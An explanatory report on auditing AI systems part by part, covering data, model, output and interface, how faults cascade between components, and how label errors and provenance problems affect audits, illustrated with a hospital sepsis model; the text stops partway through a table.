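# Auditing the internal components of an AI system: data, model, output and interface

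## What it means to audit an AI system part by part

To audit an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to check it against a stated requirement. An auditor can look only at how the whole system behaves. In a component audit, the auditor instead checks the data that go in, the model that processes them, the output, the interface through which people or programs use the system, and the links between these parts. A component audit matters most when a system gives a bad result and somebody has to find out which part to repair.

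Here, "model" means the trained mathematical core, and "AI system" means the model together with the data, software and interface that make it usable.

### Criterion, evidence and finding

Every audit has three elements. The criterion is the requirement the system has to meet. The evidence is the documents, logs, test results and interviews that the auditor gathers. The finding is the auditor's conclusion on whether the evidence meets the criterion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and each practice in its framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), pairs a criterion with evidence. Under one practice, the auditor has to establish that each component performs as intended against metrics the audited agency defined. The auditor collects test plans, code and training procedures, runs test cases through the models to check the results, and interviews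 the developers about how the components interact.

A test supplies evidence, but an auditor needs a standard to turn that evidence into a finding. Suppose a diagnostic model identifies 91 of the 100 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a set of old records. The auditor can't tell from that result alone whether the model is good enough. If the hospital had decided beforehand that the model must catch at least 95, the auditor can conclude that it fails. A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and scoring, which lets developers compare their models. A high ranking on a benchmark may be useful evidence, but its tasks may have little in common with the patients of a particular hospital.

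Some researchers define an audit more strictly. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace: an independent outside auditor, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the suspected fault. The last condition matters for component audits because testing each part alone will not reveal a defect in how two parts fit together. Inspecting the four components separately is therefore not an audit of the whole system.

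An audit also needs to state its scope. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that people who argue about "AI audits" often differ on whether an audit covers the training data and outside software libraries, and on whether it takes place before or after release. The paper also separates an audit of the system from an audit of the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. A component audit examines the system. An auditor can reasonably ask how well the hospital's management supervises its software, but that question belongs to a different audit.

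### The four components

Descriptions of AI systems usually start from the definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition includes an input, something that does the inferring, and an output. The OECD's earlier framework for classifying AI systems (2022) covers much the same parts in three of its five dimensions, "Data & Input", "AI model" and "Task & Output". The other two, "People & Planet" and "Economic Context", concern the system's surroundings.

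The interface has no dimension of its own in that scheme. Davis and colleagues list it separately, as "user-interaction". There is good reason to follow them, because the same output can lead to different decisions depending on how a screen presents it.

For example, a hospital's records software might send a patient's age, temperature and blood results to a diagnostic model through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send requests to another and receive replies. The model turns these values into a sepsis risk score between 0 and 1, which appears on a doctor's screen, perhaps with the words "high risk" beside it.

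As the OECD explains, developers use some data to build a system, and the system uses other data when it runs. In the hospital, the first kind is the old records the developers used to train the model, and the second is the current patient's record. An auditor needs to see both, which can be difficult because the developer may hold one and the hospital the other. The model is the function that turns the patient's record into a score. The output is the score and any label attached to it. The interface is the doctor's screen and the API through which other programs use the system.

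Davis and colleagues use a very similar case as their example of an audit inside a single system, in which the auditor checks whether sending health records through an API introduces formatting errors that affect the model's output. Because of such errors, the doctor may see a wrong score even when the record is accurate and the model is sound, so checking the records or the model would not reveal the problem. The auditor has to examine the API, which is an intermediary, meaning a document or mechanism that carries information from one component to the next.

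### Input, processing and output before AI

Accountants faced a version of this problem when companies moved their books onto computers. With paper ledgers, an auditor could follow a sale from the order form to the accounts. A computer using magnetic tape erased the old balance when it posted a new one, and it didn't need to print any of the steps in between. Haskins & Sells' *Internal control in electronic accounting systems* (1965), a handbook from a large accounting firm, sorts the checks on the flow of data into three groups: input controls for the steps before the computer starts work, processing controls for the operations of the program, and output controls for the final review and acceptance of the results. The firm wanted checks at each stage because data could be lost or corrupted at every transfer. For example, a clerk could miscode a document, or a punched card could go missing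 before it was copied to tape.

Many auditors preferred to audit "around" the computer rather than "through" it. CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, explains that auditing around the computer meant comparing input documents with output documents, while auditing through it meant testing the controls inside. In the 1970s two GAO auditors, Lainhart and Snyder, wrote in *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems* that auditing around the computer was probably the cheapest and easiest method, but they considered it the least effective. If an input never produced an output, the auditor could not tell where the data had disappeared.

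Lainhart and Snyder's survey of the alternatives still reads as a fair account of the trade-offs. A test deck was a set of invented transactions, some normal and some faulty, whose correct results the auditor had worked out beforehand. It could test the programs thoroughly, but it normally ran apart from live work, with less traffic and more careful operators than usual, so its results were a poor guide to ordinary operation. An integrated test facility mixed the invented transactions with live ones, so the auditor could follow them from file to file and see where records went missing or were delayed. However, someone had to stop the system from making payments on the invented transactions, which usually meant building the facility in from the start. For systems already in use, Lainhart and Snyder proposed adding two small programs. One separated the test transactions after they entered the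 system, and the other merged them back in before the results went out.

Going "through" an AI system is harder than going through a payroll program, whose instructions were written by a programmer who could explain them. An auditor can't read a neural network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, in the same way. GAO gives two reasons why an AI system may be a "black box": its workings may be inherently difficult to understand, or the vendor may keep them secret. A component audit partly avoids the first problem, because an auditor can record what passes between components without interpreting the weights. It helps less with the second, because the vendor may also control access to the links between components.

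US bank regulators applied the old division to statistical models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, divides a model into an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. "Model" there is therefore close to what this report calls an "AI system", with output and interface combined as reporting. The regulators wanted banks to validate all three components, including those bought from vendors. They also asked for special attention to system integration, because the processing component often draws on several data sources and feeds several others.

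The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, although older writing on AI audits often cites SR 11-7 as current. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version the same day. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still describes a model as something that processes input data into quantitative estimates, but it no longer lists input, processing and reporting as three components. A bank can still validate them separately, but no current text from these agencies names all three. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. In April the agencies planned to request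 information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

GAO's framework separates the parts from the whole more sharply. Of its nine practices on performance, four concern components and five concern the system, which is judged on whether its components work well as an integrated whole. Both levels include documentation, metrics and assessment, and the system level adds checks for bias and procedures for human supervision. GAO uses "component" to mean a piece of hardware or software, not data. Eight separate practices cover data, five on the data that developers use to build models and three on the data that the running system uses.

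### What published audits cover

The best overview of how far this idea has spread in AI auditing is the scoping review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026. A scoping review maps what researchers have written on a subject without pooling their results. In November 2024 the team searched six databases for documents on the auditing of AI, machine learning or algorithms. They found 4,182 and added 77 from their own collection. Software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers from the combined 4,259, and the reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of the rest. They kept 58 documents, all about how an AI system's parts, surroundings or neighbouring systems fit together.

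It would be a mistake to read 58 out of 4,259 as the share of AI audits that take integration seriously, since the search also caught duplicates and papers on using AI to audit something else. The breakdown of the 58 is more telling:

| Component | Share of the 58 documents that deal with it |
|---|---|
| Data | 87.9% |
| Model | 67.2% |
| Output | 65.5% |
| Interface (user interaction) | 48.3% |

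Data's lead over the model may be surprising, because Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. Part of the difference must come from selection, since the review admitted only documents that go beyond the model. The low figure for the interface is harder to explain, because about half of the authors who care about how the parts fit together still leave out the part that the user sees.

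A document may also discuss a component without auditing it. Of the 58 documents, 65.5% conceptualise or propose a method and do not apply an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, so the criteria vary a good deal between documents. Some authors also claim more than they measured. Davis and colleagues single out an audit of systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer. The audit reports only measures of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases detected).

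These figures describe the literature up to November 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Only 29.3% of the documents cover general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems, while 34.5% cover healthcare. The team read only English documents, relied mostly on academic databases and left out ISO and IEEE standards. Company practice could be rather different from what this literature describes.

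### Where the parts join

Davis and colleagues sort the joins by where they occur: inside a single system, between a system and its surroundings, or between systems. Inside the hospital's system, an auditor asks whether the API garbles the records on their way to the model. Between the system and its surroundings, an auditor asks how doctors use its recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first. Between systems, an auditor might ask what happens when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a separate risk model takes in the summaries. Component audits deal with the joins inside a single system, where the parts run in sequence from data to model to output to interface, which makes it easier to trace an effect back to a cause.

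The review also lists the intermediaries that auditors meet at each of these internal links. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Link | Intermediaries in the review | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data to model | Datasheets, data-sharing agreements, platforms on which people label examples, data acquisition systems, schema-enforcing systems, legacy systems | An old records database that stores temperature in a different unit from the training data |
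| Model to output | Model cards, APIs, microservices (small programs that each do one job) | A service that converts the score into "low", "medium" or "high" |
| Output to interface | Emulators, simulators, wrappers (code around another program that adapts what goes in or out), system prompts, graphical user interfaces | The screen on which the doctor reads the label |

An auditor has to treat documents differently from rules that software can enforce. A datasheet is a structured document that describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is for. A model card sets out a model's intended use, tests, results and limits. For both, the auditor checks whether the description is true and whether the people who use the dataset or model read it. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields, types and values data must have. Software can enforce it on every record, so the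 auditor can test it by submitting a bad record and checking whether the software rejects it.

An item's position in the list is only a rough guide to its place in a system. APIs are listed between model and output, although in the review's hospital example an API carries records to the model. System prompts, the instructions that a language model's operator places before the user's words, are listed between output and interface, although they reach the model before it produces any output. An auditor does better to map the actual route that information takes through the system being audited, and then check what goes into and comes out of each intermediary along it.

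Two of the qualities that Davis and colleagues found in the documents apply particularly to these links. Compatibility means that the intermediaries work together, for instance that two programs run matching versions or that an old database can still transfer its records. Completeness means that nothing necessary is missing. If a model of heart disease uses country of origin, the incoming data must be able to represent every relevant country. These checks are simple and inexpensive, yet compatibility appears in six documents (10.3%) and completeness in five (8.6%).

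## How a fault in one part spreads to the next

A fault is a defect in a component or in a link between components. A cascade is the spread of a fault's effects to later components. Suppose the hospital's sepsis model also uses the patient's weight in kilograms, but the scales in one ward send weights in pounds. The model then receives a weight of 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kg. Some adults weigh 154 kg, so the model accepts the number and calculates a score without showing an error message.

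A fault's effect depends on the components further along. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, write that components can amplify, dampen or nullify one another's effects, and a single wrong weight can show all three. The model dampens the error if it relies mostly on temperature and blood results, so that more than doubling the weight on another input raises the risk score by only 0.04. A second program then labels the score, with "high" starting at 0.60. If a patient's score rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the label stays "low", which nullifies the error, and the doctor's screen shows no trace of it. If the score rises from 0.58 to 0.62, the label changes from "medium" to "high", which amplifies the error, and the doctor may start a treatment that the patient doesn't need.

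The fault matters even in the first case, because another program may read the raw score through the API, or the hospital may later lower the cut-off. An error that used to have no effect on decisions will then start to change them.

### Errors a component makes and errors it inherits

When a model gives a wrong score, the fault may lie in the model or in the input it received. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a primary error and the second a propagated error. The paper studies self-driving cars, where cameras and laser sensors feed software that detects objects, and its results feed software that locates them. Missing a car in a clear image is a primary error, while missing one because fog has spoiled the image is a propagated error. Both appear in the log as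 a missed car, with no label for the cause. A bad image also makes a missed car more likely but not certain.

Pan and colleagues therefore describe the rate at which a component makes errors as a sum:

error rate at time *t* = λ₀ + Σ α · e^(−β(*t* − *tⱼ*))

Here λ₀ is the component's own constant error rate, and each *tⱼ* is the time of an earlier error upstream. The number α measures how much an upstream error initially raises the rate, and β measures how quickly that effect fades. If α is zero, upstream errors have no effect on the component. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, two upstream components each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each of those errors triggers 0.3 errors downstream on average. The downstream component makes another 0.5 errors of its own. The upstream components therefore cause 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 of its errors, about 19% of the total of 0.62. An engineer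 who attributed all 0.62 to the downstream component would overstate its own error rate by nearly a quarter.

The team also tested the method in a driving simulator. They injected errors into the object detectors at rates meant to imitate snow, rain and fog, fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each run, and predicted how many errors would occur in the last 20. Their predictions were much better than those of standard reliability models, which ignore propagation, when the injected errors came in bursts, but about the same when the errors came steadily. This suggests that an auditor could mistake a constant fault upstream for a mediocre component downstream.

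All of this evidence comes from simulation, and the assumption that the effect of an upstream error fades fits cars better than hospitals. In a car, a new image soon replaces the bad one, but a weight of 154 stays in the patient's record until somebody corrects it, and the model uses it every time it calculates a score.

### Why an average can hide a fault

Some invented numbers show how easily a cascade can escape notice. Suppose the sepsis model errs on 5% of clean records and on 30% of records with the wrong weight unit. If a share *p* of the records has the wrong unit, the total error rate is

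5% × (1 − *p*) + 30% × *p* = 5% + 25% × *p*

With 4% of records wrong, the total rises only from 5% to 6%. With 40% wrong, it reaches 15%. Both can be true of the same hospital on the same day, if the ward with the faulty scales supplies a tenth of the records:

| | Records | Wrong unit | Errors on clean records | Errors on wrong-unit records | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with faulty scales | 100 | 40 | 3 | 12 | 15% |
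| Rest of the hospital | 900 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 5% |
| Whole hospital | 1,000 | 40 | 48 | 12 | 6% |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row would probably find nothing. A model with a true error rate of 5% will make about 37 to 63 errors in 1,000 records by chance, so 60 errors are no cause for alarm. In the ward's 100 records, chance would produce about 1 to 9 errors, and 15 is well outside that range. The smaller sample is more informative here because the fault is concentrated in it.

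Even with correct weights, the model would have erred on about 2 of the 40 faulty records, so the wrong weights caused roughly 10 of the ward's 15 errors. New scales would lower the ward's error rate to 5%. A better model that erred on 4% of clean records would lower it only to 14.4%, if it handled wrong units no better than the old one. To see this, the auditor must break the error rate down by data source, which is possible only if somebody recorded the ward or the device along with the weight.

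### Data cascades and entangled inputs

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave an early account of why faults in machine learning are hard to contain. "Technical debt" is a programmer's term for the extra work that shortcuts taken now will create later. The paper argues that a model mixes its inputs together, so a change in the values of one input may change how much weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

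Suppose the hospital's developers retrain the sepsis model while some patients' weights are recorded in pounds instead of kilograms. Weight becomes a less reliable guide, so the model learns to rely more on age. If the ward later repairs its scales, the incoming records will be correct, but the model will still underuse weight until the developers retrain it. The fault has moved from the data into the model, so auditors would not find it by inspecting the current records.

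Sculley and colleagues described a mechanism, and the usual source of evidence for how often people encounter it is an interview study from Google. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They worked in fields such as health and conservation, where a wrong prediction can mean a missed cancer or an escaped poacher. The study introduced the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which problems with data cause harm at later stages. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project, according to *Sambasivan et al. 2021 — Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, a page of reading notes on the study.

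The 92% means that about 49 of 53 people, all in high-stakes work, remembered at least one data cascade. It is not a failure rate for AI projects, though it is sometimes taken as one. The study suggests that data cascades are probably not rare in that kind of work, and one reason it gives is that practitioners described data as the least valued part of AI. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work often involves several roles and teams, including collectors, annotators, developers and lawyers. At each transfer between them, a unit or a definition can change without anyone telling the next person.

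### Improvements that make the whole worse

Repairing one part can also cause trouble in a later one. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) looks at systems in which one model's output is another model's input. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes the first model more accurate but a later model less accurate, even after developers retrain the later one to account for the change.

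Their case study was a system of the sort a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and two others used its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. By training the distance model differently, the researchers reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then compared detection with the old and new estimates, using two designs of detector. The scores below are average precision in three dimensions, for which higher is better:

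| Detector design | Cars: old → new | Pedestrians: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 34.42 → 27.64 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.02 → 43.10 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but the same detector's bird's-eye-view score fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

To explain such results, Wu and colleagues split the later model's avoidable error into three parts:

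- **Upstream error** comes from information that the first model's output lacks or distorts. Even the best possible later model could not make up for it.
- **Approximation error** arises when the developers have chosen too simple a type of model to use the information it receives, such as one that can only separate cases with a straight line.
- **Estimation error** arises when a good enough model of the chosen type exists, but training doesn't find it, often because there are too few examples.

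Upstream error probably explains the worse results for cars. The new distance model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres. Most cars are fairly far away, so the estimates that mattered for them got worse, and the average again hid this because the overall error fell.

The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this seems to have spoiled what they learned about nearby ones. When the researchers removed the distant pedestrians from training, the better distance model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20. So the same change to the distance model harmed car and pedestrian detection for different reasons. The developers would need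 to change the distance model to fix car detection, and the detector's training data to fix pedestrian detection.

In a system with two upstream models, improving one can make the final result worse. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which the two models make opposite errors, and the later model uses this pattern to classify everything correctly. Replacing one upstream model with a perfect one destroys the pattern, and the later model then gets some cases wrong.

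The case study shows that self-defeating improvements happen in realistic systems, but it covers one dataset and the losses for cars were only about one point, so it doesn't show how common they are. A milder version of the problem appears in AI agents that write software. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and benchmarks, and concluded that improvements measured at one layer of a system often fail to reach the final result, and that many apparent failures of the model began elsewhere.

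### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Fairness, like accuracy, can be lost when parts are combined. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that classifiers that are each fair on their own can form an unfair system. Its main standard is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome.

Online advertising is their running example. A job advertiser and a grocery delivery firm compete for one space on a page. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job advertiser has an 80% chance of bidding for each of two equally qualified people. The grocery firm bids for the first person 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time, because the first is a likelier customer, and it always outbids the job advertiser when both bid. The first person then has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of seeing the job advertisement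 and the second has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9), even though an audit of the job advertiser's classifier would find nothing wrong with it.

The result also depends on which standard of fairness the auditor applies. In another of the paper's examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, group B's rate rises to 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%. In group A, the half with the lower chance rises to 75%, which brings the average to 87.5%. The classifier therefore passes a test that compares group averages when people apply once, but fails it when they apply twice. By the individual standard, the second application does no harm, because no two people's chances are further apart than before and the largest gap has shrunk from 50 percentage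 points to 25.

An advertiser who watches only group averages can also mistake a partial fix for a complete one. Suppose women see too few job advertisements because firms selling household goods bid heavily to reach new mothers. If the job advertiser raises its bids for all women, it can reach enough women without children to restore the balance between men and women, while mothers still rarely see the advertisement. The advertiser may be unable to detect this because data used for hiring often doesn't include parental status, and collecting it may be illegal.

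These proofs show that unfair combinations are possible, but not how often they occur in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite field studies that found uneven delivery of advertisements to men and women, at least one of which traced it to competition between advertisers. Dwork and Ilvento also show that a platform can keep the combination fair by first choosing an advertiser at random and then running only that advertiser's classifier, although it then shows fewer advertisements overall. Components that seem unfair can also form a fair system. They conclude that testing components individually can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

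### Between a language model and its user

A modern chat assistant gives these effects many more places to occur. Neumann and Singh sort what happens around a language model into five kinds of transformation. The last column adds invented examples from a hospital's chat assistant:

| Transformation | What it does | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities, such as retrieved documents or tools | A search returns an outdated dosing guideline |
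| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information, through a system prompt or further training | A system prompt demands answers so short that warnings drop out |
| End-user contextual | Adds the user's history, preferences or settings | The assistant applies one patient's allergy to the next patient |
| Restrictive | Blocks or removes content | A filter against drug abuse blocks a question about morphine |
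| Presentational | Changes the format | A template rounds 2.5 mg to 3 mg |

Neumann and Singh argue that auditors can't judge parts such as the search and the system prompt separately, because their effects combine. Suppose the search returns an old guideline with a notice at the end that the hospital has withdrawn it. The search has worked correctly, since it included the notice. The system prompt limits answers to two sentences, which is reasonable for a busy ward. Each part could pass its own test, but together they give the doctor an old dose without the notice.

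One example is a mental health assistant for employees. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds as if it were one. The result is a formal report to the employer about a passing complaint. Tests of the model alone would miss this. A test of the whole application might catch the report, but it would not show which step first treated stress as a crisis.

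The paper supports these claims with argument and examples but doesn't measure any cascade. Neumann and Singh describe some components as blending together like ingredients in a soup, a comparison from earlier work, and others as distinct enough to audit alone. They want audits to cover combinations of components as well as individual ones.

### When the parts run in order

In their review, Davis and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, since they treat the links inside a single system as a traceable sequence. They report that auditors often use traditional risk models at these links, such as fault trees, which are diagrams that work back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. They associate feedback loops mainly with the links between a system and its surroundings.

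The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because tracing an error is different from testing each part alone. The distance and detection models that Wu and colleagues studied ran in a fixed order with no loops. An auditor could follow every estimate from the first model to the next, but testing the first model alone gave the wrong idea of how replacing it would affect the system. So the review is right that a fixed order helps an auditor trace errors, but separate tests are not enough even then, as Neumann and Singh argue.

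The review's description fits the hospital's sepsis system well if each record passes once from data to model to output to screen. Three common features of newer systems make the description fit less well.

The simplest case is a loop, where a model's output becomes part of its later input. Suppose a hospital saves each sepsis score in the patient's record, and the model reads the old score when it calculates a new one. If a fault adds 0.04 to the score each time and half of the previous error carries over, the total error will approach 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.08. If 90% carries over, it will approach 0.40. At 100% or more, the error keeps growing until the score reaches its limit. A chat assistant that rereads its own earlier answers has the same kind of loop, although nobody can state the percentage as precisely.

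Conditional steps are components that run only in some cases. Neumann and Singh give the example of a moderation service, where flagged messages go to programs that impose sanctions and the rest go to their readers. The steps still run in sequence, but the route depends on the message. Ten independent optional steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and a fault may do harm on only a few of them.

Faults are hardest to trace in agents, because an agent chooses its tools while it works. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of system by whether they can supply the six types of information that Solozobov considers necessary to reconstruct a decision. Systems of fixed rules could fully supply five of the six, and agents could fully supply none. This is a theoretical analysis of Solozobov's own scheme, with no data from working systems, and a developer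 who logs every tool call can do better than it implies. But a complete log describes only the run that produced it. If a doctor asks the same question tomorrow, the agent may search a different database or skip the search, and the fault that caused today's wrong answer may have no effect or a much larger one.

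## Auditing the data

An auditor of the hospital's sepsis system examines three sets of data: the training data, the test data (old records that the developers kept out of training to measure how often the model is right) and the live inputs (the records of current patients). A wrong diagnosis in the training data may cause the model to learn a wrong pattern, whereas one in the test data doesn't change the model but misleads people about its accuracy. A wrong temperature in a live record usually affects only that patient. Software can check live inputs as they arrive, so the slower checks that need human judgement are mostly for the training and test data.

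*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, lists questions for an auditor to ask about data. One is whether the developers have a policy of keeping a sample of the training data for audits. Developers can easily overlook this, and without a sample, an auditor who arrives a year after training may have no training data to check.

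The main checks look like this, with invented findings from the hospital:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What the auditor computes | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and permission | A list of sources, with the licence or legal ground for each | The share of sources whose terms are missing or forbid the use | The developers sell a model trained on records whose licence allows only research |
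| Coverage | Counts by group, in the data and among the people the system serves | Each group's share of the data divided by its share of the people | Patients over 80 are 30% of admissions but 6% of training records |
| Labels | A random sample, and experts to label it again | The share of wrong labels, with a margin of error | The share exceeds the hospital's limit of 2%, even allowing for the margin |
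| Overlap | The training and test data, or at least access to the model | The share of test records that also occur in training | The same patient appears in both sets |
| Unlawful or private content | The files, detection tools and lists of known illegal material | Confirmed matches, and an estimate of what the tools missed | Names remain in supposedly anonymous notes |

### Origin and permission

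Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these collections for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a purpose. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, since a licence for the accompanying code doesn't cover it. They recorded whether the terms allowed commercial use, required credit to the source, or obliged users to share adapted versions on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

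More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites were "unspecified". The team cut this share to 30% by checking the creators' own pages and papers. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the creators had chosen, often a more permissive one. A developer who trusted the site could easily have broken a licence, although the figure doesn't show how many did. Even the creators' own terms may not settle which uses are allowed, because someone who compiles other people's writing may have no right to license it.

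A datasheet, or the public summary of training data that EU law requires for general-purpose models, can give the auditor a list of sources to start from. Some developers also review each source before training. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how the developers of a Dutch language model check for harmful language, personal information and poor quality. The developers can reject a risky source or repeat it less often in training. If they keep a record of these decisions, an auditor can check whether the final training data match them.

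A company that removes data it lacks permission to use may pass the licence check but do worse on coverage. Mahari and colleagues found that the datasets closed to commercial use contained more of the less common languages and a wider range of topics than the open ones.

### Coverage of groups and cases

In the table's example, patients over 80 have a coverage ratio of 6% ÷ 30% = 0.2. The ratio alone doesn't show that the model has too little to learn from. If the training data contain 40,000 records, 6% is 2,400 records, which may be enough. Conversely, a group that makes up 0.1% of both patients and records has a perfect ratio of 1 but only 40 records. The auditor therefore needs the count as well as the ratio. Galdon Clavell adds that the auditor should check intersections of groups, since a dataset with enough women and enough patients over 80 may still have few women over 80.

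The data should also come from the right period and region, and *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, includes a check for this. Region is a problem in MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that its professional law questions are based on US law, though this isn't always stated. A high score in law is therefore weak evidence of how well a model knows Kenyan law.

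### How many labels to check

A label is the answer attached to a record, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Checking all 40,000 would take doctors a very long time, so the auditor checks a random sample of size

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here *p* is the error rate the auditor expects, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. If the auditor expects about 6% of labels to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, the sample needs

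1.96² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.02² ≈ 542 records

Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes four times as many records, 2,167. An auditor with no idea what to expect can set *p* to 0.5, which gives the largest sample, 2,401 records for a margin of 2 points. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so 542 records would also be enough for a dataset of 40 million. But if the auditor wants the same precision for each of ten wards, each ward needs its own sample of 542.

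Gema and colleagues used this kind of sampling on MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions in each subject, 5,700 in all. More than 9% of these questions had a fault, such as a wrong answer or unclear wording. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, the team estimated that 6.49% of the full benchmark was faulty. The average again hid where the faults were concentrated. In virology, the rate was 57%, with a margin of error of at most 10 points.

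### Searching for wrong labels

A random sample is good for estimating how many labels are wrong but poor for finding them, since 542 records would turn up only about 33. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a computer to search for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound before having people check them. For each item, a model that hadn't trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. They used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, and flagged that number of items, starting with those where the probability of a different label most exceeded that of the given one. They then showed the flagged items, or a random sample of them in the largest sets, to five paid online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the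 five agreed with it.

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. The computer's error flags were useful but unreliable, as people confirmed only about half of them.

The computer also missed many wrong labels. In the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, which researchers use to compare image classifiers, workers checked the photographs it had flagged and confirmed 2,916 wrong labels, or about 6% of the set. Experts then examined random photographs that the computer had not flagged and judged 16% of those labels faulty, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. In a later audit, *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used two complete relabellings of the same photographs and found error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%.

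Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of an error. Of the 16% that the experts found faulty, 9.1 percentage points were photographs where the original label was right but another label also fitted. The relabelling behind the 11.1% figure counts such photographs as correct. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states what counts as an error.

Guo's results suggest that auditors can find wrong labels with little effort by first checking those that many models disagree with. When all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with a photograph's label, the label was wrong in 61% of cases. People often make difficult benchmarks by keeping the items that current models fail, which can also select for wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, Guo found that 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

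### When wrong labels reorder models

A model loses a point whenever it gives the right answer to a mislabelled item. If the labelling errors are random, this affects all models in much the same way. With two possible labels, of which a share ρ are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of *a* will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ

With 10% of labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 94% and 92% would score 85.2% and 83.6%. Both scores are lower than the true accuracies and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, but the better model still scores higher.

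The order can change if the wrong labels follow a pattern that one of the models has learned. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test records are wrong because a clerk entered mild cases of sepsis as "no sepsis", and that model B trained on other records by the same clerk:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label on the 900 correct records | 846 | 828 |
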